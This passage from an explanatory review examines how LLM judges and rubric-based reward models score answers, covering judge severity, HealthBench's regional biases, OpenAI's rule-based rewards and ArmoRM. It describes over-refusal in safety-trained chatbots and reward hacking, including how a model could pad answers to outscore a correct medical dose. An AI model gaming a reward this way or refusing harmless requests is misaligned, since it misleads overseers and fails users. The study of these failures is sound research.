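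Correlation can't detect a constant difference in severity because it ignores the average level of the scores. Adding 100 points to every essay's score would leave the correlation unchanged. The human scores are a rough standard for the right level because they came from essay-correction websites that did not identify their raters. This doesn't affect the 219-point gap, because that gap is a difference between judges.

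The two trained people's average scores on the English essays differed by about 1% of the scale, while the 11 AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Even after accounting for the larger number of judges, which widens the range, the judges' scores varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

A judge that is harsher or more lenient by a constant amount still ranks essays in the same order, but it causes harm when the pass mark is fixed or when developers mix scores from different judges. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the sample passed under the human reference but failed under the harshest of the inexpensive judges. Subtracting that judge's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut this share to 10%, but 16% of essays now passed when the reference had failed them. Updating a judge can also change its severity. Average scores fell by 133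 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and a school comparing two year groups could mistake that drop for a decline in writing.

Judges' severity sometimes varies across answers. On two of the four English essay sets, judges were harsher towards better essays, which narrows the score gap between strong and weak writers. On another set, they were harsher towards weaker essays. A single correction for severity would therefore be wrong for some essays.

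Unwritten conventions among human raters may be part of the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges matched the raters best where a level's description referred to something visible in the text. They matched them less well where its meaning seemed to depend on other knowledge, such as how learners of a language usually write. The researchers could not separate this pattern from a general tendency to avoid awarding top levels.

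Judges can agree more closely when the standard is more definite. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, six judges (two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded answers to 24 Taiwanese exam questions. The identity of the judge explained 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% on the Brazilian essays. On 12 of the questions, the study removed the written criteria but kept the official answer, and the judges' reliability hardly changed, going from 0.880 to 0.888. Removing the official answer too lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The judges came from only two model families and there were no human graders, but the result suggests that an official answer limits how harshly or leniently judges grade more than descriptions of good work do.

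### Agreement that comes from sharing a rubric

Developers often cite agreement between judges as evidence that a rubric works. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) examines this agreement in 105,600 evaluations, in which three judges scored 32 models on 100 writing tasks at 11 randomness settings. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores on individual answers correlated at 0.72. As with Elo scores, averaging made the judges look more consistent than they were on individual answers.

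The researchers then varied how much of the rubric the judges shared, using answers from two models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between judges was 0.24. When they all used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria, it rose to 0.62. The increase of 0.38 is about 62% of the new correlation, which is the basis for the paper's claim that rubric structure accounts for 62% of agreement. Sharing the complete rubric added little agreement for one model's answers and slightly reduced it for the other's.

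Song and colleagues call much of this agreement an illusion. A less dramatic reading is that judges with different rubrics were measuring different things, so they had no reason to agree. One purpose of a rubric is to make judges apply the same standard. The experiment had no human scores, so it can't show whether the judges were more accurate with or without shared headings.

It does show that agreement under a shared rubric is weak evidence of accuracy. In one example, two judges gave 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10 to a business plan for a private tutoring company in China, and neither identified the government's 2021 ban on such businesses. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* reports a similar failure, in which two judge models using one rubric preferred hints generated without a memory of past conversations, while human evaluators and automatic measures favoured the hints that used it. Scores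 under that rubric correlated at only 0.127 with scores under a second rubric for the same task, over 199 identical items.

### A mathematical limit on measured bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose limiting the effect of a bias without removing its cause. They first measure how far scores move when something irrelevant changes, such as the formatting of an answer. If f(D) is the list of scores for a set of answers D, and D′ is the same set after a random change of this kind, the typical movement is

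Δ* = √( E‖f(D) − f(D′)‖² )

They then pull every score towards a central value, multiplying its distance from the centre by a number α below 1, and add random noise. The final scores M satisfy

Pr( ‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ ) ≤ δ

This means that the irrelevant change moves the scores by more than a chosen tolerance τ with a probability of at most δ. In the version the researchers use, the guarantee requires

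τ > α Δ* √(2/δ)

Suppose Δ* and the tolerance are both 0.5, and the permitted failure rate is 1%. Then α must be below about 0.07, so a real difference of 2 points between two answers shrinks to less than 0.15. Shrinking the scores reduces the bias and the real differences in the same proportion. The guarantee comes from this shrinkage, because the theorem sets only a maximum for the noise and the guarantee would hold without any.

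In tests with four judges, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The researchers present this as evidence that the method preserves useful information, but a ranking that stays 99% the same also keeps nearly all of its original bias. The method is more useful for preventing small, unreliable differences from looking large. Its guarantee covers one fixed set of answers, and only biases that someone has measured or unknown biases that are no larger.

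The biases Feuer and colleagues try to bound include low schematic adherence, which they measure as √(1 − R²). They therefore count noise and legitimate changes of weight as bias. Their measure also doesn't capture how far a score moves when an irrelevant feature changes, which the theorem requires.

### When a poor fit amounts to an interpretability illusion

Changing only the judge can move the average mark by 219 points, so the rubric and the essay alone do not determine the mark. These severity results are a clear case of an interpretability illusion when an evaluator presents an essay's marks as the result of applying a rubric. The cases where judges agreed on at least 20 attributes but chose different winners are nearly as clear. A list of attribute verdicts without their weights does not determine which answer wins, although some of the 87 attributes had no clear verdict and might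 explain part of the disagreement.

Low schematic adherence is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on what the reader was led to expect. A reader who assumed fixed weights would be wrong about all four judges in the 2025 audit, but one who had read the prompt would know that the weights could change with the subject. High correlations between criteria and high agreement between judges are consistent with an illusion but don't prove one, since real differences in quality can produce both. A stronger test would replace one criterion score in a judge's reply and let the judge complete its verdict, much as researchers correct a single concept in a concept bottleneck model.

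Calculating the overall score from the criterion scores with an explicit formula avoids hidden weights, but R² is then exactly 1 for every judge, including one that gives the same inflated score on every criterion to any answer it favors.

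## Studies of the rules' content and their authors' priorities

The critics' first objection, that a rubric carries its authors' priorities, would apply even if the judge were perfectly accurate. Tests that compare a judge's verdicts with the correct ones can't detect this bias, so researchers have to study the rubric itself.

In educational measurement, a test has content validity if its items cover what matters in the subject, in the right proportions. A driving test that asked only about parking could have clear questions and consistent marking, but it would not measure whether someone can drive. A test can lack content validity because some items are irrelevant, or because relevant items are missing or count for too little.

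### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), at the AI data company Snorkel AI, apply this idea to rubrics in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, which lists nine kinds of failure. They had a language model propose categories from experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics, then revised the categories by hand. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

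| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A term has no stated standard | The summary must be "clear" and "sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact but has nothing to check it against | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices with no answer key |
| Non-atomic criterion | One verdict covers several requirements | 10 points for being clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
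| Missing criterion | Nothing covers part of the task | The task asks for a subject line, but the rubric grades only tone and grammar |
| Rigidity | The rubric is stricter than the task | Only one software library is acceptable, though others would work |
| Redundancy | One quality counts several times | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Hackability | Superficial features earn full marks | 5 points for listing ten advantages, relevant or not |
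| Misalignment | The rubric grades something the task did not ask for | Academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weights | Minor requirements outweigh the main one | 5 points for a memo's filename and 1 for its recommendation |

Careful readers can disagree about subjective, ungrounded or non-atomic criteria, which makes verdicts unreliable. The other six failures concern content validity, so even a perfect judge would reproduce them.

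Aich and colleagues tested whether measurements of a rubric can be used to diagnose its faults. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval (a benchmark of professional tasks) and half from Terminal-Bench (a benchmark of technical computer tasks), and made 720 damaged versions. A simple classifier using 17 measurements, such as the relevance of the criteria, identified the type of damage correctly 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the fault directly, was correct 56.7% of the time.

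This comparison favours the classifier because it worked from the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude saw one version at a time. Claude judged only 18% of the undamaged rubrics sound. The researchers count its verdicts on the rest as errors, but some of those rubrics may have had real faults.

### Weights that run backwards

Most of the 17 measurements examine only the text of the criteria, so they miss a rubric with good criteria and bad weights. To test the weights, Aich and colleagues used a statistic that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. A panel votes on whether each criterion is essential, and the content validity ratio is

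CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where nₑ is the number of "essential" votes and N is the size of the panel. The ratio is 1 if everyone votes "essential" and −1 if nobody does. A criterion with a ratio above zero counts as core. The researchers then compared the order of the weights with the order of the ratios, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

They also calculated failure score retention (FSR), the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting everything else. If no criterion has negative points, it is

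FSR = max (1 − wᵢ / Σ wₖ), taken over the core criteria i

Here is an invented rubric for advice to someone with chest pain, with two possible sets of weights.

| Criterion | "Essential" votes | CVR | Backward weights | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance | 5 of 5 | +1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Lists warning signs | 4 of 5 | +0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| Explains possible causes | 2 of 5 | −0.2 | 4 | 2 |
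| Uses clear headings | 0 of 5 | −1.0 | 3 | 1 |

With the backward weights, the rank correlation is −0.8. An answer that never mentions an ambulance keeps 9 of its 10 points, and one that omits the warning signs keeps 8. FSR is the higher of the two scores, so it is 90%. With the corrected weights, the rank correlation is 1, the same two answers keep 60% and 70% of their points, and FSR is 70%.

In the expert-written rubrics, the rank correlation between the criteria's weights and their judged importance averaged only 0.195. It was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics where the researchers could calculate it. In the other 12, every criterion had the same judged importance (CVR), so there was no ranking to compare with the weights.

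The average correlation is better evidence than the count of ten rubrics with correlations below zero, because some of those ten could easily have fallen below zero by chance. The paper's significance test implies that the individual correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.30. With roughly 15 criteria per rubric, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.27.

Average FSR was 95%, mostly because of the number of criteria in each rubric. If a rubric has 15 equally weighted criteria and all of them are essential, an answer that fails one still earns 93% of the points. Better weights can do little to change this. A developer who wants one failure to be decisive needs a different kind of rule, such as a cap on the score of any answer that fails to mention an ambulance. Aich and colleagues did not study such rules.

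GPT-5.5 also played every member of their "expert panel". For each task, it generated five one-line expert profiles, such as an emergency medical director and an interventional cardiologist for an audit of ambulance care, and then voted in the role of each. The audit of the rules thus also relies on an opaque judge, whose mistakes all five personas are likely to share. A negative correlation means that GPT-5.5's votes conflicted with a human expert's judgment of what was important, and the expert may have been right. A check with three other models confirmed that CVR falls when someone damages the criteria, but it did not cover the weights of the original rubrics.

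### What the wording alone predicts

The wording of a criterion might also influence a verdict regardless of the answer being judged. Bagaria and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to predict a judge's verdicts from the criterion's text alone. They used about 43,000 criteria from HealthBench and 2,500 from ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for research reports. The model scored above 0.5 on standard measures of accuracy, and sometimes above 0.8, even after they corrected for unequal numbers of "met" and "not met" verdicts.

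They argue that nobody should be able to recover the correct verdict from the rubric alone. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the rubric, because some requirements are harder than others. Suppose 90% of answers recommend seeing a doctor and 10% give the right dose of a drug. Someone who always guesses "met" for the doctor and "not met" for the dose will be right 90% of the time without reading an answer. Half of all the verdicts are "met", so correcting for an imbalance between "met" and "not met" would make no difference.

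The result could therefore come from either a biased judge or an accurate one, and Bagaria and colleagues do not claim to have established a cause. A more informative study would test whether the wording predicts the judge's errors on criteria with known verdicts. If the judge passed criteria containing the word "appropriate" too often, for instance, the wording would be a source of bias.

### Whose medical practice HealthBench encodes

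HealthBench has an unusually large group of authors. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, reports that OpenAI created HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark. Several physicians validated a shared set of 34 criteria for critical behaviour such as emergency referrals. Most of the other criteria apply to a single conversation.

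Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that basing these criteria on expert opinion risks codifying regional biases and the habits of individual clinicians. They want each criterion linked to a clinical guideline and to the strength of its evidence. *GAPS* (2025), which generates rubrics from guidelines automatically, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for ranking one point above another. Linking criteria to guidelines would make them easier to trace, but guidelines also vary with who writes them. Japan and the United States, for example, have different guidelines for classifying blood pressure.

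*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a chatbot that gives women in an underserved community in Mumbai information about sexual and reproductive health. Its 244 answers scored consistently low, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly. When asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, the chatbot described the legal position in India, but the criterion required a mention of US law. When asked what a contraceptive coil costs, it gave prices in rupees, but the criterion required a mention of US insurance and prices in dollars.

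The paper discusses seven such cases but does not estimate how many of the low scores were unfair. The questions about the law and the price did not name a country, so a criterion that requires differences between countries is reasonable for a general chatbot, though not for one built for Mumbai. In another case, a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier said she was depressed and asked for medicines. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a doctor, while the rubric called for examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues defend the chatbot because it was designed not to suggest medication, but a reader could agree with the rubric.

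*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled study from Japan, compared a machine translation of 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics with a version that physicians had adapted to Japanese healthcare. In 44 cases the conversation was the same in both versions, so a judge model could grade identical answers under both rubrics. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria with altered text and on 25.5% of those adapted specifically to Japan. When the judge graded unchanged criteria again, 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

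In one conversation about chest pain, an answer from Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the adapted one. A translated criterion worth 9 points required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met it, while 48 met the adapted version. The judge was right to fail all 54 under the translated criterion, so this bias came entirely from the rule. The rule was correct for the original conversation, which was in Brazilian Portuguese. HealthBench therefore contains a mixture of local practices, not only American ones.

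An earlier study, *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), estimated that 60% of HealthBench's criteria need adapting for Japan or do not fit its health system at all. Over a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control were defects in the original rubrics that had nothing to do with location. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication, apparently because nobody had reconciled different physicians' contributions.

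OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to these criticisms, but the critics' own work partly supports HealthBench. Dey and colleagues want to keep it as a foundation and add checks for each region. In Japan, about 91% of pairs of models kept the same order between the translated and adapted versions, and the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the change was uneven, with Claude Opus 5.5 gaining 0.078 and the small model Qwen3-8B losing 0.021. A model trained on the translated rubric would also get no credit for giving the right phone number.

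### Rubrics that models write

Chen and colleagues report in their survey that physicians' time is expensive and that most rubrics now come from language models. They cite a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. In another test, simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% without a rubric.

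Dhole and Agichtein compared rubrics written by Qwen3-14B with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. Given only the conversation, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched nothing the physicians had written. These figures depend on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. Scores under the two sets of rubrics had a rank correlation of 0.43. Giving the model physicians' rubrics for similar conversations reduced the share of missed criteria to 41% and raised the correlation to 0.55.

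One of their examples, about a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit, has a more basic fault. All ten of the model's criteria describe good behaviour, but only five carry positive points, 17 in total. The other five, such as not downplaying the urgency, carry negative points that add up to −17. A judge that applied this rubric literally would score a perfect answer at zero. The same mistake may explain why answers written by physicians averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own.

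The physicians' rubric for this question also has a problem, because it awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour but deducts 10 for recommending "light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions".

How consistently models apply model-written criteria can depend on the kind of text. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write rubrics for four kinds of text and then apply them. For chatbot conversations, different models scored consistently using criteria that Llama had written, with reliabilities between 0.73 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For summaries of biomedical research, reliability was below 0.2 on every criterion, whether Llama or GPT-4o had written it.

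Siro and colleagues conclude that each model develops its own "evaluation dialect" and interprets its own rubrics best, but their figures give this little support. They measured consistency by comparing the scores a model gave with and without worked examples in the prompt. Averaged over all models and datasets, these scores agreed 69% of the time under the models' own rubrics and 71% under human ones. On the biomedical summaries, the models also matched human scores poorly when they used human-written criteria, with correlations no higher than 0.30, so the difficulty there probably comes more from the subject than from who wrote the rubric.

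Models seem to do better when they revise an expert's rubric. GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese adaptations for Hisada and colleagues. Specialists accepted its version of 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. But the researchers had told it not to change the weights, so this doesn't show that it would set priorities well.

### Public principles and a developer's principles

If rules carry their authors' priorities, rules written by different authors should produce different models. In an early test of this, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model chooses between answers according to written principles. They trained one model on the principles that Anthropic used for Claude and another on principles from the American public, and kept the rest of the training the same.

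The public principles came from 1,002 US adults, who proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275, and divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then scored each statement s by group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that 95% of one group and 50% of the other supported would score 0.475, below the cut-off of 0.723, so it would fail even if a large majority of all participants approved of it. About half of the ideas in the final public list also appeared in Anthropic's list, but the public list put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility.

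The researchers measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions that lack the information needed to answer them, and checked whether the model fell back on stereotypes. The model trained on public principles showed less bias on all nine dimensions, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Its general ability scores were almost the same, at 72.3% against 72.4% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% against 85.2% in mathematics.

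Huang and colleagues suggest that a public principle about accessibility may explain the result for disability. Another possible explanation is a general tendency to decline to answer. The model trained on public principles declined political questions more often, and declining to guess is the right response to an underspecified question. Because only one model was trained on each list, chance could also explain some of the difference. The models are several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest, but the study's design isolates the effect of the principles unusually well.

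The public list also reflects the researchers' decisions. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, and reworded the winning statements as instructions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 legal analysis, cautions that such a process involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus formula protects minorities somewhat, but only those large and distinctive enough to form their own group.

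### Disputing a written priority

The evidence supports the objection that rules reflect their authors' priorities, and changing the authors does not remove the problem. But people can dispute a priority that is written down. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes written principles as easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Hisada and colleagues could find and replace the line that required a Brazilian phone number. A reward model trained on the same physicians' preferences might penalise the same answers, but it would have no line to correct.

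*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that edits to a rubric can pass a validation benchmark and still shift a judge's verdicts outside it, so corrections need checking as well. Publishing a rule also doesn't remove its errors by itself. HealthBench's criteria had been public since 2025, but Hisada and colleagues still found inverted and contradictory ones in 2026, after physicians had reviewed 1,030 criteria, about 2% of the total.

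## Systems trained on rule-based scores

A faulty criterion distorts rankings when a benchmark uses it, and also changes the model when it is part of a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, an evaluator scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of prompts, the model increasingly produces whatever earns points, including anything the rules or the judge reward by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains points in ways the evaluator's designers did not intend.

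### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

The hybrid evaluator that Mu and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2024 is unusually well documented. They wanted a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones or lecturing the user. Training on human ratings had not produced this reliably. For example, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

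The researchers started from a written policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For each type of request, the policy specifies a firm refusal, a gentler refusal or compliance. They broke the policy into 21 propositions, or yes/no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology." A set of rules ranks combinations of these propositions. For instance, when the right response is a firm refusal, a short apology with a plain refusal ranks above a judgmental refusal, which ranks above harmful content.

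A language model grades each response by answering "yes" or "no" to each proposition. The system uses the probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself, and multiplies these probabilities to estimate how likely the response is to belong to each of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". To tune the grader's prompts, the researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and reworded the prompts to fix the mistakes they found.

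In the formula S(x) = Σ wᵢ gᵢ(x) + R(x), each verdict gᵢ(x) is here one of the grader's probabilities, and the remainder R(x) is the score from an existing reward model, which had learned from people's ratings of helpfulness. To set the weights, the researchers used pairs of example answers in which the rules rank answer a above answer b. They chose the weights that minimise the average hinge loss:

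loss = max(0, 1 + S(b) − S(a))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the old reward model gives a good refusal 2.0 and a set of criminal instructions 3.5. The rules then have to favour the refusal by 2.5 points, 1.5 to close the gap and 1 for the lead. If the old reward model had scored both answers equally, 1 point would have been enough. The fitted weights therefore depend on how badly the old reward model ranked the examples as well as on how important each rule is, so a new reward model would need new weights.

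### Where learned judgement comes back

People wrote the rules, but a model supplies something at every step.

| Step | What people supply | What comes from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the training prompts | The written policy | The label that says which rules apply to a prompt |
| Verdicts | The propositions and 518 labelled answers | The probability that each proposition is true |
| Example answers for fitting | The flaws each example should have | The text of the examples, and the check that they have those flaws |
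| Weights | The correct order of the examples | Scores that the weights have to correct |
| Total | The decision to keep the old reward model | The old reward model's score |

In the first row, human labels agreed with 85% of the automatic labels that called for compliance. The human label may have been wrong in some of the other cases, but where the automatic label was wrong, training would have penalised a correct refusal. A perfect grader could not have prevented this, because it would have been applying the wrong set of rules.

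Accuracy rose with the grader's size, from an average of 44% for the smallest grader to 68% and 75% for the next two and 94% for the largest. These figures may be slightly too high, because they come from the same labelled answers that the researchers used to tune the prompts. The largest grader was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language but only 82.9% of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, so the graders' mistakes affected the chatbots' behaviour.

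The weights bring back less judgement than critics might expect, because the researchers fitted them to an order that follows from the written policy rather than to anyone's overall preferences. Gaebler and colleagues instead fitted weights to a language model's rankings.

### What the 2024 results support

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a chatbot roughly the size of GPT-4. They summarised each one with an F1 score:

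F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here, a is the share of answers without unsafe content, and b is the share of harmless requests that the chatbot did not refuse. The table gives the results from human raters.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
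| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained on rules needlessly refused 3% of harmless requests, against 15% for the one trained on human safety ratings, but the one trained on human ratings was safer. F1 weights the percentages of unsafe answers and needless refusals roughly equally, and by that measure even the chatbot with no safety training beats the one trained on human ratings. A developer more worried about unsafe answers could reasonably prefer the one trained on human ratings.

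The gap also reflects how hard it is to collect good ratings. The first version of the chatbot trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its training data had included a low-rated answer, so the reward model had seen too few examples of a refusal being wrong. A rule against refusing harmless requests doesn't need such examples. The researchers added refusals to the data and trained again, and the table shows results for this corrected version.

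The automatic tests used new prompts but reused the propositions that had supplied the reward, so a chatbot that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could have scored too well. The F1 scores above instead come from members of the research team, who rated answers to 353 prompts without knowing which chatbot had written them. The rule-trained chatbot also scored higher than the one trained on human ratings in the automatic tests, at 94.4 against 91.1. Blinding stops raters from favouring one chatbot, but these raters knew the policy well and probably shared its priorities.

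In further tests on smaller chatbots, the full system reached an F1 of 94.1, compared with 93.1 using simple hand-set weights and 92.7 without the old reward model's score on safety prompts. These results suggest that most of the balance between safety and helpfulness came from the rules and the grader. A developer could have had a more readable evaluator with a slightly lower F1, although the hand-set weights did much worse at producing refusals in the right style until the researchers multiplied them by ten.

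The researchers also added the rules to a reward model that had learned to be overcautious from human ratings. This cut needless refusals by about 16 percentage points. The rules offset the reward model's overcaution but did not remove it, so changing either the rules or the model could bring the needless refusals back.

### ArmoRM and weights that change with the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, took a different approach. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 named scores for an answer, including honesty, safety and code style. A small network then reads the prompt and decides how much each score should count:

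S(p, x) = Σ wᵢ(p) rᵢ(p, x)

Here p is the prompt, x is the answer, and rᵢ is the predicted score for quality i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. They change with the prompt because safety should count heavily for a question about weapons but hardly at all for one about algebra. The scores come from training on eight sets of ratings, and the network learned its weights from pairs of answers with known preferences.

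The network takes only the prompt as input, so it assigns the same weights to any two answers to that prompt. Suppose it gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Answer A scores 0.2 higher than answer B on helpfulness and 0.4 lower on safety, so A wins by 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.02. A reader can see that the result was close and that weights of 0.65 and 0.35 would have reversed it. An ordinary reward model outputs only a total score for each answer.

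A reader can't tell from the weights why the network produced 0.7 and 0.3, or what it will produce for the next prompt. If the people who supplied the preferences undervalued safety in some kinds of conversation, the network could learn to do the same. An auditor could find this by collecting the weights for many prompts, but not from any single score.

The scores' names are also less informative than they look. They come from the original datasets, two of which have their own "helpfulness" score. About 200 people in the US rated one dataset, and GPT-4 rated the other. At least two of the 19 scores rate overall quality, and a reader who sees a high weight on one of them can't tell which trait mattered.

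Length is a good example of what can hide inside a named score. Wang and colleagues motivate their design with an imagined reward model that bases 60% of its score on length, which a reader would notice and correct. In practice, they found that most of ArmoRM's scores correlated strongly with verbosity. A long answer could therefore gain points under "helpfulness" even if verbosity had no weight at all. They corrected each score like this:

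rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × (verbosity score)

Each λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across one large dataset. The correction is sensible, but it adds another set of weights that don't appear in the network's output. Even with zero correlation across the dataset, long answers can still gain on some kinds of prompt and lose on others. The correction may also penalise an answer that is longer because it contains more of what the user needs.

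ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, and the ordinary reward model the researchers built it from scored 83.6. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but in this case a more readable design did not reduce accuracy.

### What interpretability research adds

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied the 64 main components of ArmoRM. ArmoRM's score is close to a linear readout of its last internal state, which is the sum of contributions from the components and the initial input. Nadaf could therefore divide the score among the components, as a reader can divide a rubric total among the criteria. Nadaf then replaced each component's activity on the better of two answers with its activity on the worse one and measured how much the score changed.

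Components with larger contributions to the score did not tend to have larger effects on it when changed, so the division did not show what the score depended on. The rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.28 for a pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, 0.13 for correctness and 0.08 for safety, an average of about zero. One likely reason is that other components can compensate when a late one changes. An early component may also contribute little directly but affect everything that comes after it.

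This is weak evidence about ArmoRM because it covers only one pair of answers for each quality. Nadaf also used an average of the 19 scores, so the experiment did not test the prompt-dependent weights. Still, the experiment illustrates that an exact breakdown of a total score can be a poor guide to what caused it. To find out what in an answer raised its helpfulness score, a researcher would have to change the answer and score it again.

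### Adding up the verdicts or leaving the total to a judge

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues gave each prompt its own list of criteria, which neither of the previous systems does. OpenAI models wrote a rubric from a reference answer for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, and the researchers used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They compared explicit aggregation, in which a formula combines the verdicts on individual criteria, with implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives the whole answer one score, here from 1 to 10.

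Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with training with a judge that had no rubric, it gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training scores and graded HealthBench, so some of the 31% could come from learning what that judge scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way because its questions have known correct answers.

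The researchers describe explicit aggregation as easier to interpret and control, but say it may be brittle. Labelling criteria as essential, important or optional seems to have made little difference. In one test, the HealthBench score was 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them. This fits the finding that judges tend to apply their own priorities.

Rubrics mainly raised scores, and they made the choice of judge only slightly less important. Across judges of different sizes, models trained with rubrics scored between 0.250 and 0.279, while models trained without them scored between 0.220 and 0.254, which is only a slightly wider range.

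### How easy criteria make up for an essential one

One medical prompt concerns a 65 kg man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

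The table scores two invented answers with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for explicit aggregation. The first explains the problem at length, mentions the risk of correcting it too fast, and recommends giving all 780 mEq. The second says only to give about 150 mEq, because a full correction at once would be dangerous.

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Unsafe long answer | Safe short answer |
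|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula (essential) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows each step, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Does not give the full dose without mentioning the risk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
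| Total out of 5.3 | | 2.9 (55%) | 2.6 (49%) |

The answer that recommends five times the proper dose wins even though every verdict is correct, because its credit for describing the patient makes up for the wrong dose. Any weighted sum allows this kind of compensation unless one criterion outweighs the combined weight of the others that an answer might meet instead.

Training can reward a model for exploiting this. Describing the patient earns 0.7 points and choosing the right dose earns 1.0, but the description only requires copying figures from the question. A model that often gets the dose wrong can raise its score more easily by adding descriptions.

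### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether this happens in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts using a weighted sum of separate verdicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the model's answers on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for the individual conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's shared, physician-validated criteria, which the training did not use.

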